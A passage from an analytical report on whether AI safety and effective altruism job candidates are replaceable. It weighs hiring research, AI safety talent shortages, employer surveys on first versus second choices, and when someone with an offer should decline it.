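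A high threshold is dangerous. People who say they should apply only if they are probably the best of the ten are roughly saying they should apply only if they are in the top tenth. If all ten follow that rule, nobody applies about a third of the time, and when anyone does, there is usually only one applicant.

A moderate threshold can fail in the same way if candidates are too modest. Suppose everyone underrates themselves by one standard deviation and follows the above-average rule. Each candidate applies only 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody applies rises to 18%. If everyone overrates themselves by the same amount, 84% apply, which is almost the same as having no threshold. When the application is short and the field is small, setting the threshold too low is therefore safer than setting it too high. Candidates should use a rule of applying unless they are clearly below the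 usual standard, rather than applying only if they are probably the best.

If whether candidates hold back is unrelated to their skill, as the bystander post suggests, then holding back works like tossing a coin, which is the worst of the four rules for the quality of the hire.

All four rows assume that everyone follows the same rule, which real candidates won't do. Regan's two steps help here too. If 50 of 100 candidates will apply regardless, the other 50 should treat those applications as given and ask how many more would be useful. In the lawn example, Regan imagines 500 selfish people who cross so often that the grass can't be damaged any further, so everyone else might as well cross too.

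### Do capable people hold back?

A coach who works with leaders in effective altruism believes that replaceability is a main cause of impostor syndrome and indecision in the movement. Some clients conclude that they would be bad people if they took a role when someone better existed. Many already hold responsible jobs, so somebody presumably thought they were capable. But people who don't worry about replaceability have less reason to discuss it with a coach, so we can't use these reports to estimate how many good candidates stay away.

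Much better evidence comes from the job-platform experiment in Pakistan, where the extra applications did almost as well as ordinary ones. *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More* followed 9,838 people and about 1.1 million pairings of a person with a suitable vacancy. Calls inviting people to apply raised the share of pairings that led to an application about sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.5%.

The calls gave no new information about the jobs and put no pressure on anyone to apply. In separate experiments, reducing the money or time needed to apply had little effect, so the obstacle was probably the mental effort of starting, which people sometimes can't face when they are ill or busy at home. In another experiment, the platform encouraged people to apply more indiscriminately, and the extra applications did much worse. So the result supports making it easier to apply for suitable jobs, but not applying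 for everything.

The researchers found no sign that the extra applications reduced other users' chances of an interview. But most of the employers' applicants came from outside the platform, so the study could easily have missed such an effect. It also measured interviews, which reflect what employers thought of an application and are weak evidence of how well the person would have done the job.

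Research on gender and job applications looks more directly at people who underestimate their chances. In *Whether to Apply* (2024), Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni report that in fields people associate with men, qualified women were significantly less likely to apply for more challenging, better-paid work than similarly qualified men. An earlier version, *When to Apply?* (2021), sets out the decision as a formula. A person applies if

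P × A1 + (1 − P) × A0 − c ≥ A

Here P is the chance candidates think they have of getting the job, A1 and A0 are what they get if they succeed or fail, c is the cost of applying, and A is what they get by not applying. P depends on how good candidates think they are and how good they think they need to be. Someone who judges their own ability correctly can still decide not to apply because they overestimate what the job requires.

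Coffman and colleagues found both kinds of pessimism among women. They asked students, mostly Harvard undergraduates, to rate how qualified they felt for real jobs, and then studied online workers whose skills they could measure. Women tended to rate their own ability lower in these fields. Among people who rated themselves equally, women thought it was harder for anyone to qualify than men did. In a third experiment, on an employment website, very few qualified women applied for an advanced job. More of them applied when the advert explained the requirements more clearly, but the effects on men were mixed.

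These results are easy to exaggerate. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (2022), which reports an experiment with 10,468 people, says evidence is lacking for the common claim that men apply when they meet 60% of the requirements and women only when they meet all of them. *Do women only apply when they are 100% qualified* (Salwender, 2024) found that women wanted to be better prepared before applying and had more fears about it, but in its experiments these differences didn't reliably affect whether people intended to apply.

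The replaceability argument depends heavily on how strong a candidate imagines the best rival to be. One commenter under the bystander post had scored about 135 on several IQ tests. Surveys of LessWrong, a forum whose readers overlap with the effective altruism movement, had put the average there at 140 or more. The commenter concluded that they would almost never be among the top candidates for a job unless it required rare skills. When a later estimate put the average at about 128, the commenter wrote that this reversed the consideration, though their own ability hadn't changed. Neither estimate should have influenced them so much, because IQ is a crude guide to job performance and a forum's readers aren't the people who apply for any particular job.

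### How far this applies to altruistic candidates

Most of the people in these studies wanted a job for themselves. Some held back because of effort or doubt, and would presumably have been pleased to learn they were the strongest applicant. An altruistic candidate may hold back deliberately, out of worry that getting the job would leave a better candidate without one. A phone call would help someone who kept postponing the form, but it wouldn't address that worry.

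In Coffman and colleagues' formula, a lower chance of success (P) always makes applying less attractive. But for an altruist who fears displacing others, it also makes displacement less likely, as the previous section explained.

The general evidence applies best to errors of judgement. Altruistic candidates can misjudge their ability or the hiring bar like anyone else, and clearer adverts might help them too. The studies don't show how often people decide not to apply because they think someone else would fill the job, or whether those people are as good as those who apply. To find out, an employer could invite a random selection of people who had decided not to apply to do so, record their original reasons, and assess them alongside the other applicants.

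Experiments on volunteering are closer to the altruistic case. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), researchers find that people volunteer less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but typically don't find that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, point to differences between people as a solution. If everyone can see who is best placed to act, they can all expect that person to do it. Candidates who can't see one another can't coordinate this way.

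Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, offer another explanation, which is that some people want to be the one who helps. In their experiment, everyone in a small group received $10 except one unlucky member. Any of the others could volunteer to give up $1 or $4 to help that person, and only one volunteer had to pay. By looking at whether people volunteered immediately, at the last moment or not at all, the researchers estimated how many were of each type:

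| Type | Share when helping cost $1 | Share when helping cost $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to be the one who helps | 22% | 15% |
| Will help if nobody else does | 38% | 15% |
| Would rather leave it undone | 21% | 40% |

These figures are from when volunteers stayed anonymous. Another 19% at the lower cost and 12% at the higher one volunteered at some point in between, perhaps as an unthinking compromise or because they didn't want to crowd out someone keener. The shares at the higher cost add up to only 82%, probably because the 15% reported for people who would help if nobody else did is a misprint. The researchers' method implies 33%. When the group learned who had paid, the share who wanted to be the one to help rose to 36% at the lower cost and 19% at the higher one.

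A candidate who thinks carefully about replaceability behaves like the people in the second row, who want someone to do the work but would prefer it to be someone else, provided that person is good enough. A movement that teaches its members to think this way may be turning some eager volunteers into people who wait. None of these experiments tested that, and the stakes were a few dollars.

Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that people who want to help are common enough to solve the problem unless a task needs widespread participation. In their study, one person was enough to help the unlucky member, and anyone's money would do. But to fill a job well, an employer needs applications from many people it won't hire, including some who would have been happy to leave the job to others.

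## In AI safety hiring today, would someone else fill the role?

If a good candidate stays out of a hiring round, the employer may hire someone equally good, hire someone worse, or hire nobody. The replaceability argument assumes the first. In the earlier example, the candidate would produce 10 in the role and 5 outside it, and the runner-up would produce 4 outside it. If the runner-up would do the job equally well, the candidate taking it lowers their combined total by 1. If the runner-up would produce only 6 in the role, it raises the total by 3, and if the role would otherwise stay empty, by 5.

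All three outcomes happen in AI safety, and which one is likely depends mostly on the type of job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), the broadest overview, reviews posts and documents from roughly the past three years, collected in late April 2026. Its author had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on a few people who publish a lot, mainly at MATS and at Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Some of the figures come from the author's unpublished research. The review is therefore more reliable on which roles are hard to fill than on how hard they are to fill.

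### Fellowships and research jobs

Research fellowships, which usually give newcomers a few months of work with a mentor, look like the easiest positions to fill. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the review. Pivotal reports accepting about 3%. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Among those who completed every stage, the 2025 rate was about 7%.

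But the review also found that many fellowships didn't fill all their places. These included at least a few of the 15 to 20 programmes that train people for governance and policy work. The review doesn't give the number of empty places or establish why they were empty. Perhaps too few applicants were good enough, or staff reading thousands of applications missed some who were. Either way, if someone such a programme would have accepted doesn't apply, a place stays empty.

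Some programmes accept more people than planned when the applications are very good. ERA, which runs a summer research fellowship, once did this, taking 31 of 631 applicants. The replaceability argument works best for programmes that have a fixed number of places and fill them all. There are probably many of these, since *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) describes far more applicants than organisations can accept. But a low acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a programme would add places for good applicants.

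Supervision is often scarce after a fellowship. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 and found that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers. Each can mentor only a few before quality suffers, so employers look for people who can work with little guidance. A junior researcher who takes a job probably uses supervision that another junior could have had. If a senior researcher stays away, the employer may lose both their work and the juniors they would have supervised. MATS also reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, although they don't need to be great researchers.

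These were impressions from interviews, mostly about technical work, and MATS did not count vacancies. Internal limits on headcount also stopped some larger organisations from growing, even though they had the capacity. If one of them has a single approved post and two good finalists, and one accepts the job, the other can't be hired.

The evidence on AI companies is thinner. MATS found that they rely heavily on their own engineers for jobs that turn safety research into working products. If an outsider doesn't apply for one of those jobs, it may therefore go to an engineer from another team who already knows the company's systems. Security jobs may be harder to fill. The review cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI-company positions on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, and it found very few programmes that train people for this work.

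### Hundreds of applicants and no hire

The contrast between applications and hires is sharpest for generalists, a loose term for people who run operations, manage programmes or build up the field. According to anecdotes the review collected, many of these openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Employers usually want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find people with only one of the two.

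One organisation discussed in the 2026 interviews with career changers and employers received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who immediately seemed qualified to advance. But interviewees also described posts that stayed open for months and employers that explicitly preferred leaving a post vacant to risking a bad hire.

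The interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented. The criticism that employers are too cautious also came from the professionals. The figures of 670 applications and 20 good candidates come from separate accounts, so they shouldn't be combined into a success rate.

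Those 20 people were not necessarily ready to be hired, either. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. If most of the 20 would fail a trial, the employer may have one suitable person or none.

A fieldbuilder who matches senior operations staff with employers made a rough count in July 2026. Of 27 searches over the previous six months, only seven had ended in a hire. Many had lasted at least four months and drawn hundreds of applicants. A few more employers hired someone in the following month, so some of these roles were filled late. Even so, a senior operations candidate who didn't apply for one of these roles had little reason to assume that someone else would soon fill it.

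The same person at first thought there were hardly any suitable people, then changed their mind after speaking to about 100 people, many of them senior. Quite a few had relevant experience and had studied AI safety seriously, but employers had rejected them at the first stage or after a long process. If those rejections were mistakes, employers are partly causing their own shortage. That is a good reason to improve hiring, but it doesn't make a successful candidate more replaceable. If an employer has wrongly rejected ten people who could do the job and the one it wants declines, the post will stay empty.

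Surveys of employers also suggest that senior roles are hard to fill. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, reports difficulty finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. The career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys in which employers had most trouble filling senior management and operations posts. These surveys don't show how often employers end up hiring nobody.

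A vacancy in senior operations can limit how many other people an organisation employs. A post can also be filled badly. The review suggests that when an organisation can't find a new leader, a researcher may take over out of a sense of duty. The organisation then has a weaker leader and one fewer researcher, though outsiders see no vacancy.

Scarcity also varies between employers. The same interviewers began *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* by speaking to seven people on the hiring side, mostly in governance and fieldbuilding. One leader of a small, established research organisation said that hiring for operations was no longer among their main problems, because a personal referral had filled the last gap. Referrals were the most common route into these jobs. A candidate outside the referral networks can't tell whether the employer already has a good substitute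 in mind.

### When the employer says nobody is next in line

The most direct evidence that a role might stay empty comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), Jake Mendel recalls receiving an offer from the team and learning that no other candidate was left. The team hoped to hire three or four more people when Mendel wrote the post, and Mendel expected that if someone declined an offer, the team would most likely have one fewer person as a result.

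A colleague made the same point in May 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) wrote that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the result is often "just one fewer grantmaker". Coefficient Giving routinely closed hiring rounds with fewer hires than it had planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. When a reader asked in the comments why it didn't make an offer to the runner-up, lukeprog replied that it sometimes does, but that often too few applicants meet its standard, and managers have too little time to spend on people who don't.

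Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised for at least ten people across five teams, with some of the jobs in biosecurity. In June, a rejected applicant posted an email saying that the hiring round had received over 1,500 applications, or roughly 150 per job at most.

Mendel, writing before that round, thought the main problem was that fewer people applied than one might expect. The technical team wants people who could succeed as researchers, but most such people would rather do research. Those who know the field well are usually settled in other jobs, and some strong researchers lack other qualities that grantmakers need. Mendel expected the team to lower its standard slightly, but thought lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term harm. Mendel acknowledged that this might be the wrong tradeoff.

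Both writers were trying to attract applicants, so they had reason to stress how much each person mattered, and neither says how many places went unfilled in past rounds. But they are well placed to know about their own employer's decisions. Lawsen (2026), another grantmaker at the same organization, worried that the roles would go unfilled but offered to help people find work elsewhere if they would do more good there.

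Some readers doubted that the field needed more grantmakers. One estimated that it had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and thought each grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that much of the job is creating new projects. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why the money couldn't simply go to established organisations that could use it. These objections are about the value of the work, q1. If they are right, an empty post matters less than Coefficient Giving thinks, but someone else is no more likely to fill it.

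### Why a large number of applicants proves little

A role is replaceable only if the employer has another person it would hire. The number of applications is a poor guide to this, because it has to be multiplied by the share of applicants who meet the employer's standard, which outsiders seldom know. Suppose a candidate is good enough for a single post, and each other applicant has the same independent chance of being good enough too:

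| Applications, including the candidate's | Share of other applicants good enough | Average number of suitable alternatives | Chance that there is no alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 670 | 1 in 200 | 3.3 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 14% |

The post with 670 applications could be the easiest or the hardest of these to fill. The fieldbuilder's conversations suggest that the employer might overlook half of the suitable people, which would raise the 3.5% in the second row to about 19%.

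When a hiring round has several places, the chance of displacing someone depends even more on the share of applicants who are suitable. Suppose Coefficient Giving had ten posts and 1,500 applicants, all suited to the same kind of work. A successful candidate would displace someone only if at least ten others were good enough. The chance of that is about 93% if one applicant in 100 is good enough, but about 22% if it is one in 200. The person running the round can tell which case applies, but a rejected applicant can't tell from the figure of 1,500.

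A large number of applications is still some evidence of good applicants. If two employers advertise the same job with the same requirements, the one with more applicants probably has more good ones. But application counts are a poor way to compare a general communications job with a specialist post, and applicants may become less suitable as adverts spread. A commenter under one applicant's complaint about crowded job openings guessed that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications for one role had no chance.

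### Hiring everyone above a bar

Some employers have no fixed number of jobs. Kuhn calls their approach threshold hiring and gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example. According to Kuhn, the firm expands as fast as it can find people able to do the work, so someone who accepts a job there doesn't cause it to reject anyone else. If that person declines, the firm has one fewer employee.

Kuhn wanted to show that people who earn to give can't dismiss the harm their employer does by assuming someone else would do the same work. The same applies to the good people do in AI safety jobs. When Coefficient Giving has more posts than suitable candidates, someone who turns down a job may not be replaced, and the same is true of a fellowship with empty places.

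A commenter called Paul objected that the bar itself has to come from somewhere. If more good people enter an industry, each additional hire becomes less valuable and firms gradually raise their standards. So a person who displaces nobody this year may make it slightly harder for others to get in later. Economists describe the overall effect with two elasticities, which measure how strongly employers' demand for workers (e_d) and people's willingness to work (e_s) respond to pay. In the simplest model, one more willing worker increases total employment by

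e_d / (e_s + e_d)

If the two elasticities are equal, the fraction is one half. If employers will hire any number of people at the going wage, e_d is infinite, the fraction is 1, and nobody is displaced. Benjamin Todd, replying to Kuhn, suggested that the fraction is usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

By Todd's figures, taking a job displaces between 0.2 and 0.8 of a person. In the report's opening example, where the runner-up would produce 8 in the role, accepting the job gains 5 − 4p, with p the number of people displaced. That is between 1.8 and 4.2, compared with 1 if the candidate displaces a whole person. But Todd was describing ordinary labour markets. Hiring at AI safety charities depends on donors and managers as well as pay, so the right figure for them could fall outside this range.

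Paul's objection has some force in AI safety. MATS has become much more selective as interest has grown, which is roughly what Paul would predict. Coefficient Giving says its biggest constraint is people, not funding, but lukeprog says it can hire only so many early-career staff before it needs more experienced managers. A junior hire may displace nobody in the current round and still use up management time that would have gone to a junior hire in the next one, whereas an experienced manager would make room for more junior staff.

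### Is talent really scarce?

Many applicants see crowded job openings and conclude that the field has all the talent it needs. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Siobhan Ball (2025) described applying for about 25 jobs in effective altruism since January of that year. Each attracted hundreds of candidates, and one attracted more than 1,200. Ball argued that most of these jobs, such as mid-level communications work, don't need a rare talent, so employers could skip the long search and hire a competent person from a shortlist.

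Another applicant, Nick (2026), asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why organisations with money don't create more jobs if their work is so urgent and so many strong candidates want to do it. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the particular skills and knowledge a role requires, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take them on. Nick answered that employers with money should then spend it on managers and training. Technology companies that badly needed staff during COVID-19 hired quickly and trained people who weren't perfect fits, and Nick expected organisations working on urgent problems to do the same if they were really short of people.

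These applicants are probably right that many capable people can't find jobs, and that "we need more people" is misleading to someone about to be rejected 25 times. Nick is also right that an employer can choose to be less selective. The comparison with technology companies is weaker, because a large company can absorb more bad hires than a team of ten. Another commenter made this point about Google, which had nearly 50,000 staff in 2013.

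But an employer may not hire any of the capable people available. Suppose Ball is right and an organisation could fill a post well from its shortlist, but it keeps searching for someone better and hires nobody. Talent isn't scarce and the organisation has made a mistake, but the role is still empty, so a candidate who does meet its standard makes a large difference by accepting.

The applicants' argument is much stronger for jobs that employers do fill. If an employer is sure to hire someone for a communications job, and ten of the 300 applicants could do it well, the person hired may be only slightly better than the runner-up. Some employers disagree and value their first choice well above their second, but Ball's experience is a reason not to assume that every job in an important field is hard to fill.

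Figures on repeated adverts give some idea of how common the two situations are. A commenter who works with an animal-advocacy job board told Ball that it had published about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers readvertised 18% of the roughly 380 jobs that the board considered high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Most of the high-impact jobs were therefore advertised only once, though some of those may have stayed empty, and animal advocacy may differ from AI safety. The seven hires from 27 senior operations searches suggest that vacancies can be far more common in some kinds of role.

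The word "generalist" makes the dispute worse. Emily Marais, a web designer, spent six months volunteering and studying to try to enter the field. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, she describes the effort required as excessive. A commenter replied that if generalists were in huge demand, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and that people should at least say "highly skilled generalists". Ben West, who was trying to hire some, wondered how to put that in an advert without only testing applicants' self-confidence. Asking for "senior" people would put off talented young ones, and asking for specific past achievements would exclude people who could learn.

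In late 2026, an experienced operations lead, research manager or grantmaker should take seriously the possibility that the job would otherwise go unfilled. A recent graduate applying to a popular fellowship that always fills its places should expect that someone about as good would take their place. Most other candidates are somewhere in between. For them, the number of applicants is a less useful guide than whether the employer filled all its places last time, has advertised the same job before, or has extended the deadline. In the 2025 round, Mendel invited applicants to say on the form if they were applying only because they might be hard to replace, and promised to tell them if enough other good candidates applied.

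## Should someone with an offer decline it in favour of the runner-up?

By the time someone has an offer, the employer has ranked them first, and declining directly affects who does the job. Whether they should decline depends largely on how much better they would be than the runner-up.

The forum post *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* advises people with an offer to assume they were the best candidate, which is a sensible starting point. But the post also describes it as "almost certainly true" that they would do the job better than the next person, which is too strong. With ten applicants, the earlier estimates put that chance at about 57% after one structured interview and a little over 60% after a very good hiring process.

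The size of the difference between the candidates also matters. In the post's example, a fundraiser brings in $1 million where the runner-up would have raised $800,000. According to the post, a small difference in skill can also have a large effect, since a donor might give $1 million to one fundraiser and nothing to a slightly worse one. That can happen, but nobody knows in advance at which meeting it will. If the better fundraiser would persuade such a donor 60% of the time and the runner-up 50%, the difference is worth $100,000 on average.

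### What employers think the difference is worth

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked employers how much money they would need to make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first in a typical hiring round. It then asked how much they would need to make up for leaving the role empty. The 25 respondents were attending a meeting for leaders of organisations that support the effective altruism movement.

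| | Junior role | Senior role |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value of getting the first choice instead of the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Mean value of filling the role instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| How much more the first choice is worth than the second | 48% | 46% |
| Share of the role's value that depends on getting the first choice | 33% | 31% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Some forum discussions quote a junior figure of $50,737 for the first row, but the published survey now gives $88,737.

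A few very high answers pull these averages up. The median value of getting the first choice was $50,000 for junior roles and $225,000 for senior ones, and answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Rethink Priorities also found that the median ratio between the two answers was about 5 for junior roles and 4 for senior ones, so a typical respondent valued the first choice about 25% more than the second in a junior role and 33% more in a senior one. These percentages are probably a better guide to an ordinary hiring round than the 48% and 46%.

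Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several said their answers might change if they had longer to think. Some found these questions too difficult. The respondents worked mostly on building the movement, so AI safety employers might answer differently. A version of the survey for other organisations drew only seven responses, and only five of those covered the hiring questions. Those answers gave no sign that the other organisations valued hires less.

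### Reasons to doubt the employers

Forum users soon pointed out that employers gain from a large gap, because it encourages talented people to apply and flatters existing staff. Respondents had also probably seen their first choices at work, whereas they had met the runners-up only in interviews, and an employer almost never finds out how its second choice would have done.

One critic pointed out that the junior average implies an organisation would be about as happy with its first choice working two-thirds of the hours, for the same salary, as with its second choice working full time. The critic found that hard to believe of most roles. Another commenter defended large estimates, arguing that even a slightly worse hire could take up more than 60 hours a year of managers' and colleagues' time.

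The percentages may also overstate the difference in the work itself. An employer that leaves a role empty saves the salary, and the survey doesn't make clear whether respondents subtracted it. If they did, and a junior employee costs $100,000, the first choice's work is worth about $372,000 and the second's about $283,000, a difference of 31% instead of 48%.

People who run hiring rounds also disagree. A recruiter with more than six years' experience at the Centre for Effective Altruism couldn't remember a case where the top two candidates were indistinguishable, and guessed that the top candidate might often be twice as valuable as the runner-up. Someone who hired mostly for operations roles at Rethink Priorities usually chose fairly arbitrarily between several good people. That person suggested that the Centre might screen more heavily for shared values, leaving fewer candidates at the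 end. If so, the gap depends on what the employer is looking for, and a candidate would need to ask the employer about it rather than rely on a general figure.

### Putting the money into the comparison

If the employer would certainly hire the runner-up, taking the job does more good when the candidate's advantage over the runner-up in the role (q1 − q2) is larger than their advantage outside it (o1 − o2). In the average answer for a junior role, q1 − q2 is about $89,000, so declining does more good only if the candidate's outside option is worth at least that much more than the runner-up's. For a senior role, the threshold is about $455,000. The median answers give thresholds of $50,000 for a junior role and $225,000 for a senior one.

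These are sums of money for the employer to spend, so a candidate comparing an alternative with them has to estimate how large a donation to that employer would do as much good. The question didn't specify how long the person would stay. If a junior employee stays for three years, $89,000 is about $30,000 a year. A candidate who would otherwise donate $60,000 a year to equally good organisations could pass that test, provided the runner-up's alternative was worth less than about $30,000 a year.

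The threshold rises if the employer might not hire the runner-up. Suppose the candidate's outside option is worth $150,000 and the runner-up's is worth $50,000. If the runner-up is certain to be hired, declining is better by about $11,000. If the chance of that is below about 92%, accepting is better. Rethink Priorities notes that the median respondent valued a junior second choice at $95,000, which may be little more than the cost of employing them. For such an employer, leaving the post empty could be almost as good as hiring the runner-up.

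The runner-up's outside option is still the hardest number to estimate. One forum commenter used to assume that a runner-up would soon find work nearly as valuable. After seeing how many good people couldn't get junior jobs, the commenter thought it more than 50% likely that the runner-up would either be out of work for a long time or keep an ordinary job and donate modestly. That lowers o2 and makes declining more attractive, but only for candidates with a good alternative of their own. If the candidate would also struggle to find other work, o1 falls too and the two changes cancel out. The extreme case of a low o2, discussed earlier, is a runner-up who might join a capabilities team.

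### Can more applicants make the top candidate harder to replace?

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explains how the runner-up for a job could be much worse than the winner, even with hundreds of applicants. It simulates hiring rounds of different sizes under two assumptions about how much people's performance varies.

If performance follows a normal distribution, like height, the gap between the top two applicants shrinks as more people apply and levels off at around 0.3 standard deviations. If it follows a log-normal distribution, like income or academic citations, most people achieve modest results and a few achieve many times more. A larger pool is then more likely to contain someone exceptional, and the gap grows.

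The table gives average results for both. In the log-normal columns, the median applicant produces 1, and someone one standard deviation above the median produces 2.7.

| Applicants | Normal: gap between the top two, in standard deviations | Log-normal: best applicant | Log-normal: second best | Log-normal: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
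| 1,000 | 0.29 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 7.6 |

80,000 Hours concludes that, in the log-normal case, a top candidate becomes less replaceable as the pool grows. This is right in absolute terms, because the employer loses more output if the top candidate declines, and a candidate has to weigh that loss against their outside options. As a proportion of the top candidate's output, however, the runner-up's output rises from 54% with ten applicants to 72% with 1,000.

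The result depends on performance being very unequal. If someone one standard deviation above the median produces only about 1.5 times as much as the median person, the gap between the top two applicants stays the same however many people apply. 80,000 Hours was unsure which distribution fits real jobs. It had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine, but suspected that it varies much more in research. It also noted that applicants may be more alike than the general population, since people who would be terrible at the job don't apply and the most talented look for more senior posts.

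The table assumes that the employer knows who is best, and mistakes in selection weaken the effect further. In a follow-up test, 80,000 Hours added an error that typically multiplied a candidate's real productivity by between 0.4 and 2.2, and the gaps shrank. But if that range covers 95% of cases, scores and performance still correlate at about 0.9 on a logarithmic scale, far better than hiring research suggests. With a correlation of 0.42, the figure for structured interviews, the first-ranked person's expected lead over the second barely grows with the number of applicants, from 0.63 with ten to 0.65 with 100.

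The same reasoning can be used to check the survey. With ten applicants and a very good selection process (validity 0.61), someone one standard deviation above the median would have to produce more than three times as much as the median applicant for the first choice to typically be 48% better than the second. For a 25% gap, they would have to produce about twice as much as the median, which is easier to believe of research or management.

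Employers may know more about candidates than they learn from tests. In interviews in late 2025, AI safety employers told MATS Research that they relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted. That could justify more confidence in the ranking. But some also said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

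When an employer hires several people at once, the candidate's rank matters as well. One organisation told 80,000 Hours that it found it hard to choose between many similarly good candidates, but it was hiring ten people. In the log-normal simulation, the difference between the tenth and eleventh candidates is only a twentieth of that between the first and second. If any of the ten declines, the eleventh gets a place. Very little is therefore lost if the tenth declines, but the first would also be replaced by the eleventh, who is further behind them than the second is.

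### What to ask the employer

The employer can answer some of these questions better than anyone could with a model. A candidate doesn't need the runner-up's name or details, and shouldn't ask for them.

| Question | What it helps to estimate | How far to trust the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there someone else you would hire if I declined? | The chance of a replacement | Quite far, because the employer usually knows |
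| What did you do the last time someone declined? | The chance of a replacement | Quite far, because it has already happened |
| Would you search again or leave the post empty? | The cost of a vacancy | Moderately, because plans change |
| How close were we, and what would I do better or worse? | The difference between q1 and q2 | Least, because it is a judgement about work nobody has done |
| Would you recommend the other person elsewhere? | The runner-up's outside option | Moderately, because a recommendation may not lead to a job |

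The recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism encouraged people with an offer to ask about the runner-up, and said the centre would generally be open about it when two candidates were close. Other employers may be more guarded. They want the person they have chosen to accept, so they have more reason to praise that person than to admit that the runner-up is nearly as good.

A candidate should therefore give more weight to an answer that goes against the employer's interest. Suppose the top two candidates are equally likely to be close or far apart. The employer says they are far apart 90% of the time when that is true, and half the time when they are close. Hearing "You were well ahead" then raises the chance of a wide gap only from 50% to 64%, while hearing "It was very close" raises the chance of a close contest from 50% to 83%. These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry will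 hold wherever employers exaggerate in one direction.

It helps to ask for specifics. "You were the only finalist who could run the project without supervision" is more informative than "we were really impressed", and the candidate may also know whether the first claim is true.

Candidates shouldn't expect the employer to tell them to work somewhere else. In reply to the forum question *Should and do EA orgs consider the comparative advantages of…*, someone close to a few organisations said they hadn't heard employers discuss where an applicant would do the most good. They thought most organisations were overconfident about their own importance. They also thought organisations would prefer to leave the choice of job to applicants, who may have good reasons the employer can't see. An employer might mention that another job could be more valuable, but would still make the offer.

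*More sharing of top candidates*, a memo written for the 2025 Meta Coordination Forum, argues that employers don't do enough to refer finalists they couldn't hire to other employers. Asking the employer about recommending the runner-up may prompt it to do so, which would weaken the case for declining.

### The cost of declining late

Candidates often refuse job offers. In a survey of the general job market, Gartner (2026) found that only 48% of candidates accepted their most recent offer in the last quarter of 2025, down from 85% two years earlier. People who apply to AI safety organisations probably accept more often because they care about the work, but an employer would still be careless not to plan for refusals.

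Timing matters because runners-up don't wait indefinitely. In one of the earlier examples, the runner-up had poor prospects elsewhere, and declining was better than accepting as long as the chance of a replacement was above about 71%. Suppose the chance is 90% on the day of the offer. Declining immediately is then better by 1.3 units. If the candidate thinks about it for a month while the runner-up looks for other work, and the chance falls to 60%, declining is worse by 0.8 units. And if the runner-up has found a good job by then, their poor prospects are no longer a reason to decline.

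If the employer has to start again, it spends more staff time on hiring and the role stays empty for longer. *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, a forum post by someone who has run hiring rounds for several organisations, estimates that hiring a direct report takes 50 to 60 hours of their own time and a similar amount of other people's. Repeating all of it would take 100 to 120 hours, or about 6% of a working year. The vacancy is usually the larger loss. If the new search lasts four months and the person would have stayed for two years, the employer loses a sixth of the role's value.

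A candidate can avoid much of this by asking about the runner-up as soon as the offer arrives and giving the employer a date for the decision. Someone who already knows they would decline the offer regardless of who the runner-up was should withdraw before the final interviews. Accepting the job and leaving after a few weeks is worse than declining or withdrawing, because by then the employer has rejected the runner-up and spent time training the person who left.

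### Better work elsewhere, or modesty?

A candidate can decline because they have something better to do, or because they think the runner-up would do the job better. In the first case, they are relying on the value of their alternative (o1), which they know more about than anyone else. In the second, they are disputing the employer's estimate of how much better they would do the job than the runner-up (q1 − q2), although the employer has met both people and the candidate has not met the runner-up.

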